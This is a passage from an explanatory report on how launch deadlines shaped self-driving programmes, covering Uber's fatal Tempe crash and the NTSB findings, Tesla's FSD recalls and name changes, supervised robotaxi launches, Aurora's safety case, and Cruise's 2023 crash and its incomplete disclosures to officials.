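| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible; the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
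| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane. Its designers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for this.

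The braking restrictions mattered only in the last 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay would have lowered the impact speed only to 31 to 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been 22 to 24 mph, which pedestrians usually survive. Passengers feel a rapid build-up of braking as a jolt, so limiting it made the ride smoother. The NTSB's report doesn't explain why Uber chose this limit.

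The Volvo's own system might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, a car using it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found in closed-course tests that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

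Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

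Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, a problem called automation complacency. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone policy in the previous year, and the company dismissed nine of them.

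### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving unit:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of its vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

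It attributed all three to the unit's inadequate safety culture. It also named two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated-vehicle testing.

The unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, although he had no experience in the field. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking could be technically reasonable in an experimental system that made mistakes. But it objected that Uber had also designed the system not to brake when braking could only soften a crash, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second person, so safety depended almost entirely on one driver's attention.

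### Did the deadline cause these decisions?

The evidence is different for each decision.

| Decision | Reason Uber or its engineers gave | Evidence of a link to a date |
|---|---|---|
| One person per car | Simpler recording; more cars could test | Fairly strong: Uber wanted to test faster, and at about the same time was trying to launch a service "as quickly as possible" |
| Restricting hard braking | Sudden manoeuvres and false alarms could cause crashes | Suggestive: the email came two days after the comfort requirement |
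| Switching off Volvo's braking | Radar interference and conflicting commands | None |

The broader push to launch a service explains Uber's one-driver policy better than the demonstration does. The policy came before Hanson's document, so his requirement can't have caused it. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a post on 4brad, self-driving consultant Brad Templeton took Business Insider's article as confirmation that Uber cut the crew because of the demonstration. The article says only that the cut let Uber log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers.

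The braking email is harder to interpret. An employee pointed out that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride, and some of Business Insider's sources believed that leaders wanted Khosrowshahi to think the car was more advanced than it was. But an engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer blamed poor communication between teams, which often didn't know that another team had disabled a feature. The sources were seven people from a unit of about 1,100, and several were angry with their managers. The engineers who wrote the email had a good reason for the change and might have made it even without a planned demonstration.

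A safety reason for limiting the brakes doesn't explain why Uber kept testing at 45 mph, at night, with one person in the car. If engineers don't trust software to brake, they can drive more slowly, add a second person or stay on a test track until it improves, though each of these takes time or money. After the crash, Uber resumed testing at 25 mph with two people in each car, and it reported that removing the one-second delay had not led to more false alarms. A programme in less of a hurry could have worked this way from the start.

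The record therefore supports the claim that haste contributed to the conditions in which Herzberg died. It doesn't show that anyone restricted the brakes to please Khosrowshahi, or that the crash would have been avoided without his planned ride. Khosrowshahi never took the ride. Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Business Insider attributed this to the crash, while Uber said he had cancelled his April visit to Phoenix for other reasons.

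### From a date to a smaller safety margin

A deadline can make testing more dangerous even if nobody decides to accept more risk. Proving that a car is safe takes millions of miles, so managers who have to show progress by a certain day need a proxy that is easier to measure and seems to track safety, such as miles driven, miles between interventions or the smoothness of a ride. Engineers then tune the car to improve the proxy.

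Suppose a car brakes hard 200 times in 1,000 miles, 199 times for shadows and once for a person. If engineers stop it from braking hard, they remove 200 bad experiences from the figures, but the car also no longer brakes hard for the person. This reduces the safety margin because the safety driver has to catch that case, and a programme that has also halved its crews to collect more miles is less likely to catch it. Miller criticised the mileage measure in particular, arguing in 2019 that it brought little except reduced public safety, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019).

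Warnings should interrupt this process, but the managers who receive them would miss the demonstration date if they acted. Business Insider's sources said Meyhofer had been showing frustration with people he saw as naysayers. The managers may also have seen little reason to worry, because the cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times without killing anyone.

Uber sometimes kept the pressure for a demonstration from weakening safety. Engineers objected to the January 2017 target and got it changed. In October 2016, Uber's truck division staged a 120-mile beer delivery in Colorado with nobody in the driver's seat, after a month of trials with safety drivers on the same route. The trip proved very little about the truck's general safety, but Uber added precautions for it instead of removing them. Police vehicles surrounded the truck, and the company fitted an extra emergency stop button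 beside the driver in the sleeping berth.

### Uber's reforms and the sale of the unit

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state, and in May Uber closed its Tempe operation. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let its own system brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked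 in time. The result is reassuring about this one failure, but engineers who know about a crash should be able to prevent it in simulation.

Uber also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It expected to need until 2024 to complete a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that its precautions work. The employees who spoke to Business Insider doubted that the culture had changed. Most of the leaders remained, and in September 2018, with the cars still off the road, senior managers heard that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

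In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora for about $4 billion in Aurora shares and invested $400 million in the company, according to Everything-PR. Uber now offers rides in other companies' self-driving cars, including Waymo's. Khosrowshahi said in April 2025 that self-driving cars would have to be around ten times safer than human drivers for people to trust them (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

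### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish its safety management system, but directed most of its recommendations at regulators. It asked NHTSA, which sets federal vehicle standards, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. At the time, the assessments were voluntary and NHTSA did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

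The NTSB also urged Arizona to require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. When the NTSB published its report, 20 months after Herzberg's death, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one person in the car and no application.

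## What companies release when the date arrives before the technology

Companies whose technology wasn't ready by the announced date have released the software anyway, restricted where the cars could drive, kept an employee aboard, changed the description of the product, or waited. Many have combined several of these. The choice affects who is at risk when the car makes a mistake and how much outsiders learn about the technology.

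| Response | Example | Who bears the risk | What the audience learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release an immature version | Tesla's FSD beta, from 2020 | Owners, their passengers and everyone else on the road | How the software drives with a person correcting it |
| Narrow the operating area | Waymo near Phoenix, 2020 | Road users inside the area; the company, which has fewer customers | That the system works there, but little about other places |
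| Keep a human in the vehicle | Waymo, 2018; Tesla in Austin, 2025 | The employee, passengers and other road users | What the service is like, but not whether the car could manage alone |
| Redefine the product | FSD becomes "Supervised" | Customers who paid for the original product | That the original isn't ready, if they notice the new wording |
| Wait | Aurora's trucks, 2024 | Investors and employees | That the date was wrong, and that the company would not launch without finishing its checks |

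### Tesla's FSD beta

On 20 October 2020 Tesla began sending a beta, or unfinished test version, of FSD to a small group of drivers. It was driver assistance, like everything Tesla had sold until then. In March 2021 the group was still tiny, and employees drove nearly all the cars, but the group then grew quickly. The last three figures in the table come from recall reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA.

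| Date | Cars in the FSD beta |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 824 |
| October 2021 | 11,728 |
| January 2022 | 53,822 |
| February 2023 | 362,758, including some still waiting to install it |

Tesla at first admitted ordinary owners to its Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta based on a score for how carefully they drove. In November 2022 it dropped that requirement and offered the beta to anyone in North America who had bought the FSD package. The score was a sensible way to choose people to supervise the software, but it didn't measure whether the software was ready for a larger group.

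Uber's safety driver in Tempe was a trained employee, while most of Tesla's testers were customers who had paid thousands of dollars for the package. Tesla required them to acknowledge their duty to supervise before they first used it. Pedestrians and other drivers had no say in whether the testing took place around them.

### Three recalls

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released an update that made some cars brake for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to two computer chips that could lose contact when a car woke from a low-power mode. The software then misjudged how other vehicles were moving, which could set off a false collision warning or emergency braking. The braking could lead to a rear-end collision.

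Customers began reporting problems on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla had cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it either switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking or restored an earlier version of the software. Engineers reproduced the fault by that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday. Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes.

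Tesla responded quickly, and its testers could have missed the fault without being careless, because it occurred only after a particular sequence of events. But customers found it on their first morning with the update, and some of them lost a working safety feature until the fix arrived.

The second recall concerned a deliberate choice by Tesla. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla set seven conditions for its use, including that the owner had enabled it, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and agreed to disable it after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs. Letting cars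 do so was a questionable decision, but the conditions show that Tesla had at least thought about it.

The largest recall, in February 2023, covered every car in the beta. NHTSA had requested it on 25 January. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) that the software could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" at lights that had been yellow for a while, at some stop signs, where the speed limit changed, and in turn-only lanes, where the car might go straight.

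NHTSA described the defect more bluntly, as software that might let a car "act unsafe around intersections". It wrote of cars passing stop signs and entering a junction without coming to a complete stop, whereas Tesla referred to the "perceived duration" of the stop. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths.

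Tesla's notice *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall* lists what the update changed. At a yellow light, for instance, the software would now weigh how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would take to clear the junction, a judgement drivers learn to make early on. The recall is good evidence that the software was still immature when Tesla offered it to more than 360,000 cars, but it does not explain why Tesla released it so widely, since a company in no hurry can also misjudge when a product is ready.

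### Former employees and the removal of radar

The best evidence of haste comes from interviews with former Tesla employees who worked on the software, which the Washington Post published in March 2023. Autoblog (2023) quotes the newspaper's account of developers who had to work at a "breakneck pace" and release the technology before it was ready.

John Bernal, a former test operator, said Musk kept tweeting that the technology was nearly ready when the team was "nowhere close", which forced everyone to work even harder, according to the Australian motoring site CarExpert. He also said progress inside the company was very slow while "the public wanted a product in their hands". If he is right, Musk's forecasts created the demand that the team then had to satisfy.

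Tesla dismissed Bernal in February 2022 after he posted videos of FSD in action. The company alleged that he had used the technology improperly, so he may have a grievance. But a former Autopilot engineer, speaking anonymously, also recalled knowing that it "would not be safe" to put the software on the streets, and others described a culture in which people who opposed Musk lost their jobs. Former employees who talk to a newspaper are more likely to be unhappy than those who don't. Their accounts make it likely that Musk's optimism put pressure on the engineers, but they don't link any of the three recalls to a deadline.

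The same sources criticised Musk's decision to remove radar. Tesla announced in May 2021 that new cars would rely on cameras, and it later began switching off the radar in existing cars. CarExpert reports that Musk wanted to cut costs and overruled engineers who warned that raindrops or bright sunlight on a camera could cause basic errors. NHTSA received 107 complaints about unexpected braking in three months, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months, which is about 23 times the monthly rate.

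Some of the former employees blamed the missing radar for the increase. That is plausible, but Tesla was also selling more cars and expanding the beta, and drivers are more likely to report a fault after reading about it. The engineers also disagreed about removing radar. Three people who had worked on the project told the New York Times, in an investigation carried by the Deccan Herald, that some engineers supported Musk because radar could be inaccurate and was hard to reconcile with camera images. Eight former Autopilot engineers thought his comparison between cameras and human eyes was deeply flawed. Electrek, which spoke to Musk at about the time of the change, reported that he was mostly frustrated with the quality of the radars and believed a higher-definition one would help.

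On this evidence, Musk removed radar mainly for cost and engineering reasons rather than to meet a deadline. The episode still matters to buyers of unfinished products because Tesla altered cars that people already owned. In 2022 it also stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors. Some new cars arrived without features such as Summon, which moves the car with nobody inside, because the cameras could not yet support them.

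### Launching with a human aboard

Waymo has also launched with less than it had promised. In November 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, announced that its minivans were driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody at the wheel, and that members of the public would ride in them within months. Waymo then aimed to open a commercial service by the end of 2018. It launched Waymo One on 5 December that year for several hundred people who had already been trying its cars, but each car had a safety driver. Waymo said the drivers were there at first for riders' comfort and convenience.

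Tesla's launch in Austin followed a similar pattern. In January 2025, Engadget's *Elon Musk says Tesla will launch a robotaxi service in Austin* reported that the cars would have no human driver and would use the unsupervised version of FSD. In April, according to Mathews (2025), Musk promised paid rides in fully autonomous Model Ys, with 10 to 20 cars on the first day. When the service opened to invited riders on 22 June, the driver's seat was empty as promised, but a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, so the driving was still supervised.

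| Stage | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service opens with an employee in each car | December 2018, Phoenix suburbs | June 2025, Austin |
| Some customers ride with no employee aboard | Autumn 2019 | January 2026 |
| Passengers ride without an employee in a second metropolitan area | Late 2022, San Francisco | April 2026, Dallas and Houston |
| Extent in December 2026 | 15 cities | Eight metropolitan areas without monitors, and the Bay Area with safety drivers |

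Waymo limited its first driverless rides to a small group of customers. It opened them to the general public in October 2020, 22 months after the launch, but in an area about half the size of the one it had served with safety drivers. In effect, it gave up territory to remove the safety driver. In San Francisco, which took longer, Waymo began charging for driverless rides in August 2023 and opened them to everyone in June 2024.

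Tesla carried its first passengers without a monitor seven months after launch, compared with almost a year for Waymo, and reached a second metropolitan area after ten months, compared with about four years. However, Tesla started much later, after Waymo had shown that such a service was possible. It also removed the monitors gradually. By July 2026, thirteen months after launch, rides without a monitor accounted for only 15% of the miles its paying customers had travelled, although the total mileage appears to include the Bay Area.

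Tesla has narrowed its operating area as well. Before the Austin launch, Musk contrasted Waymo's city-by-city approach with Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere". BNN Bloomberg reported that by July 2026 he and his executives were discussing the details of individual cities. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said regulation differed from one city to the next. Tesla's robotaxis cover about 690 square miles around Austin but only about 25 each in Orlando and Tampa. Waymo also takes the cautious approach of starting small in a new city.

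An employee in the car protects people only if they notice a problem and can act on it. Waymo's safety drivers could steer and brake, while Tesla's monitors could only stop the car, which gave Tesla less protection but made its cars look more impressive in photographs. The employee may also carry the legal risk. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

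Riders on a supervised service can judge the waiting times and how smoothly the car brakes. They would need to know how often the employee on board stepped in, and what would have happened otherwise, to judge whether the car could drive without the employee. The company therefore learns far more from such a launch than the public does.

### From "full self-driving" to "Supervised"

When Tesla began selling the FSD package in October 2016, "full self-driving" meant that the car would eventually complete a journey with no action from the person in the driver's seat. In April 2019, Musk said that the cars Tesla was then building had everything they needed except better software, according to Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019). He predicted they would be "feature complete" by the end of the year and need no human oversight by the middle of 2020. This split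 the original promise into two milestones, and "feature complete" was much easier to claim.

The version that customers received in October 2020 was called "Full Self-Driving (Beta)". People generally expect a beta to become the finished product after more testing. But that December, Tesla told the California DMV that even the final release of City Streets, the beta's main feature, would still be driver assistance.

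In spring 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the FSD name. Regulators had objected to the name for years, and the new label is the clearest of the three about what the driver must do. It also allowed Tesla to end the beta without delivering the car it had described in 2016. That car became a separate product, "unsupervised" FSD, with its own target dates. Forrester's *Tesla Seeks To Join The Robotaxi Party With Cybercab* reports that at the Cybercab's unveiling in October 2024, Musk promised that owners of suitably equipped Model 3s and Model Ys would be able to take their eyes off the road in 2025, on at least some highways in California and Texas.

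The supervised product has sold well. 苏 reports that it had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, and that more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with one. People who signed up under the new label knew they would have to supervise the car, and many presumably think it is worth the money. The change in wording hurts people who paid years ago for a car that would drive itself, because Tesla can now point to a finished product with almost the same name.

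### Owners' cars in Tesla's fleet

Tesla's October 2026 plan narrows the product again. The robotaxis' software would reach customers' cars with FSD 15, but owners could at first use it only within Tesla's managed fleet and, Lambert concluded, only where the robotaxis already operate.

There are good engineering reasons to start this way. Tesla could choose the roads, check the cars, provide remote help and take every car out of service at once if it found a fault. That would be much harder with cars that owners could send anywhere. But Mehrotra (2026) noted in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* that Tesla had not given details of earnings or insurance. Until it does, owners can't tell how much of the risk they would be taking or how much they would earn.

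Musk first described a fleet of customers' cars in 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he hoped owners could add their cars in 2026, for example while they were on holiday, and that he compared the idea to Airbnb. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own* that he repeated the 2026 date that July. The 2027 date is therefore a delay to the robotaxi scheme as well as to unsupervised driving.

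Tesla presented the plan when a shareholder asked when to expect "FSD unsupervised in customer cars". A customer's Model Y carrying strangers around Austin would match that description, but it would not drive its owner to work in Denver, which is closer to what people thought they were buying in 2016.

Some of those buyers may get neither. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that shareholders also asked when owners of Hardware 3 cars would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. The question ranked fifth, with the support of 652,900 shares, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

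Tesla also hopes to deliver a few Cybercabs to private customers by the end of 2026. Dow quotes Moravy as saying Tesla would "start small" and learn about delivery, ownership and fleet management. But Tesla will learn less about ownership than about delivery if the owners can't yet use the cars.

### Waiting for a safety case

A company that postpones a launch needs a way to decide when it has waited long enough. Aurora used a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms had prepared safety cases for decades before anyone wrote one for a driverless truck.

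The argument begins with one broad claim, in this case that Aurora's trucks are acceptably safe to drive themselves on public roads. Engineers break it down into narrower claims until each is specific enough to check. In the framework that Aurora first published in 2021, the broad claim depends on five others:

- The truck drives proficiently when everything is working.
- It stays safe when something fails.
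- Aurora keeps finding and correcting weaknesses.
- The truck can cope with misuse and with hazards it can't avoid.
- The company is trustworthy enough to run it.

To support the claim that a truck stays safe when equipment fails, engineers must show that it can detect the loss of a sensor and still reach a safe stopping place with the equipment that remains. They can test both abilities by disabling sensors in simulation and on a closed track. If the truck sometimes fails to notice the loss, this claim is unsupported, and so is the broader claim that depends on it. The engineers must then fix the truck or restrict its use, for instance by keeping it off roads without a hard shoulder.

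Specifying the routes and conditions in which a vehicle will operate limits the evidence a company needs before launch. Aurora's first driverless service ran on one route, between Dallas and Houston, in daylight and good weather, so the company did not need evidence about driving in snow or city centres.

A safety case also helps when a company has driven too few miles to demonstrate safety statistically. Aurora's trucks had driven about three million miles under supervision before the launch. Even if they had driven those miles unsupervised without a death, by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as 100 deaths per 100 million miles. Aurora could not have justified the launch from mileage alone, and had to rely on thousands of tests and the argument that connected them.

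By October 2024 the company had completed most of the case for the Dallas to Houston route. It moved the launch from the end of the year to April 2025 to finish the validation. That April it completed the case and began hauling freight with an empty driver's seat.

On 16 May Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that a person would sit in that seat after all. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for this because they contained some prototype parts. Aurora said its tests, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements, showed that nobody needed to be there, but it respected the request. Observers had already been riding in the back on some trips. Aurora moved them to the front and said they would not drive.

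Nothing in that account suggests the software had failed. PACCAR had its own reputation and liability to consider, and Aurora's argument evidently did not settle the matter. But the change made the launch harder for outsiders to interpret, because they could not tell by looking whether a truck needed its observer.

A more general weakness of safety cases is that the company that wants to launch usually writes them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the danger. Aurora published its safety case framework, but outsiders could not check all the evidence behind it. The company's decision in 2024 to postpone its launch is some reassurance, because it shows that the process could delay a launch that investors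 were expecting.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Investors pay for each extra month, and employees may lose their jobs if the money runs out, so a company with little cash will find it much harder to wait than Aurora did. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer than human drivers, a delay also means some people die in crashes the trucks would have avoided.

### Is a limited launch just normal engineering?

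Releasing self-driving cars in stages makes sense because test driving alone can't prove a fleet safe. A few cars in one suburb are a better start than 10,000 across the country. Drug companies likewise give a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers before they try it on thousands, and software companies often send an update to a small share of users first.

Tesla's faulty update of October 2021 shows the benefit of releasing software to a beta group first. The company received 39 reports from a group of 11,728 cars, or about one for every 300. If reports were equally likely from every car, a trial on 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one, and a trial on 1,000 would have had a 96% chance. Tesla could probably have found the fault by sending the update to less than a tenth of the group and waiting two days. Without a beta group, it might have sent the fault to far more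 people.

A company need not apologise for launching on a small scale. A limited launch is prudent if its limits match the system's known weaknesses and the company has decided in advance what evidence would justify relaxing those limits. The company should also be able to reverse the launch quickly and should expose no more people to risk than the test requires.

Aurora's first route and Waymo's decision to shrink its Phoenix area when it removed the safety drivers both fit that description well. Tesla's FSD beta fits only partly. Tesla showed it could withdraw a release within hours, but it expanded the beta group about thirtyfold in 16 months without publishing what the software had to achieve first.

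The objection doesn't excuse a company that claims a limited launch fulfils a larger promise. After Tesla opened the beta to all its North American FSD buyers in late 2022, it recognised $324 million in revenue that it had deferred until it delivered more of the package. The accounting may well have been correct, since the package included driver assistance on city streets. But those buyers were still waiting for a car that could drive itself. Two months after the wider release, NHTSA asked Tesla to recall the software.

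Musk had promised cars "with no one in them" in Austin, but the service opened with a monitor in every car. That day, he called it the "culmination of a decade of hard work". Waymo was less boastful in 2018, but it also obscured the shortfall by describing its safety drivers as a comfort to riders when it was evidently not ready to operate without them.

If Tesla lets customers' cars join its fleet in 2027, it will probably be right to limit them to areas it manages. It could still tell the people who bought FSD in 2016 that it owes them a car that drives itself everywhere outside those areas.

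## How Cruise expanded quickly and lost its permits

Cruise, the self-driving company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, missed its first launch date by about two and a half years but kept its investors and permits. It lost its California driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street and its staff failed to tell state officials about the dragging.

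### From a 2019 launch to a billion dollars by 2025

In November 2017 GM told investors it planned to launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019. Its president, Dan Ammann, said GM would be ready "in large scale, in the most complex environments" if it kept up its current rate of change (Insurance Journal, *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019*, 2017). Tesla's staff later explained Musk's forecasts to the California DMV in much the same way. The week of GM's announcement, Cruise showed reporters its cars, which had trouble with double-parked vehicles and traffic cones.

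GM had a strong motive to be optimistic. It took in about $30,000 from an average vehicle, while Ammann thought a robotaxi could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life.

By April 2019, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was declining to repeat the goal (White, 2019, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*). In July, Ammann, who by then ran Cruise, postponed the launch without giving a new date. He wrote that "move fast and break things" was the wrong approach to safety-critical systems. Missing the date did Cruise little visible harm. GM's shares slipped by at most 0.6% on the morning of the announcement, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported, and Cruise had recently raised money at a valuation of $19 billion.

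Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco. GM had already announced much larger targets. In October 2021, Ammann showed investors a graph of the fleet growing to a million or more vehicles by 2030, according to NBC DFW. GM also forecast that Cruise would earn up to $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to SlashGear's *GM's Cruise Just Made An Audacious Autonomous EV Prediction*.

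Kyle Vogt, the co-founder who succeeded Ammann, added a nearer target in September 2022: $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Insurance Journal (2022) noted that this was half of what GM was investing in Cruise each year. At $20 a ride, Cruise would have needed about 960,000 rides a week, nearly twice what Waymo reported in October 2026. When Vogt set the target, Cruise had at most 70 driverless cars running at once, though he planned to double or triple that number by the end of the year.

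GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, repeated both revenue targets in the summer of 2023, while Cruise was waiting for permission to expand in San Francisco. He acknowledged "a lot of scepticism" but said, according to EV inFocus, that "it is time to start putting up the numbers".

### San Francisco in 2023

Cruise needed approval from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether a company may run driverless cars on California's roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge passengers. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* records that Cruise asked in December 2022 to expand its paid service, which was then limited to part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

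City officials could object but had no vote. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation to the CPUC, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) counted almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began. ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco* put the June total at 120. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports that year of cars interfering with its work, for example by blocking a fire station or driving into an emergency scene. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, told the CPUC that the cars were "still not ready for prime time", according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*.

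These counts combine Cruise's cars with Waymo's, depend on who reported a problem, and don't allow for mileage, so they can't show whether the cars were getting worse or just driving more. The companies held the data that could have settled the question, but Cruise had redacted its figures on unexpected stops in a public filing. Nicholson and colleagues asked the CPUC to measure performance and to let the fleets grow in steps.

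The CPUC instead voted 3–1 on 10 August to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares for Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) points out that they could already give free rides at all hours, so the decision changed less than many people thought. However, it removed a commercial reason to stay small. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected that the CPUC had neither limited the size of Cruise's fleet nor required the company to report its street incidents.

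The next day ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood and caused a traffic jam, according to the California Globe. On 16 August the city asked the CPUC to suspend its decision. A day later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and its passenger was hurt. Cruise halved its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the DMV investigated. Hull (2023) described this as an order, but in Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* the DMV says that Cruise "agreed" to it, so the two were evidently still on working terms.

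### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street side by side. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and drove off.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what its car did. According to Luu's published notes on the investigation, Exponent found that the woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The car began to brake only in the last quarter of a second before impact, and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

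The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car did not slow down until she was in front of it. No driver could have stopped in the time left after she landed, but a former self-driving executive told Luu that most people would have come to a complete stop when they saw such a collision in the next lane. Luu guessed that most would have slowed down.

The car then stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a minor side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car set off again with the woman underneath it, reaching 7.7 mph. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

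The car could have travelled up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. It stopped after about 20 feet because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. She survived with serious injuries.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what staff had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

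At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a staff chat channel that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after the collision. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. At 6:28, staff received a link to a 45-second video showing the dragging.

Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered correcting the company's public statement, which had not mentioned the dragging. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, they left it unchanged because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters into that afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, although senior members of the team knew by then that this was false.

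Cruise contacted five sets of officials that day:

| Time on 3 October | Officials | What Cruise showed them | Whether they discussed the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The full video, with interruptions | No, but Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Probably the full video, with connection problems | No |
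| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst denies this | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times, without problems | Yes, because the officials asked |

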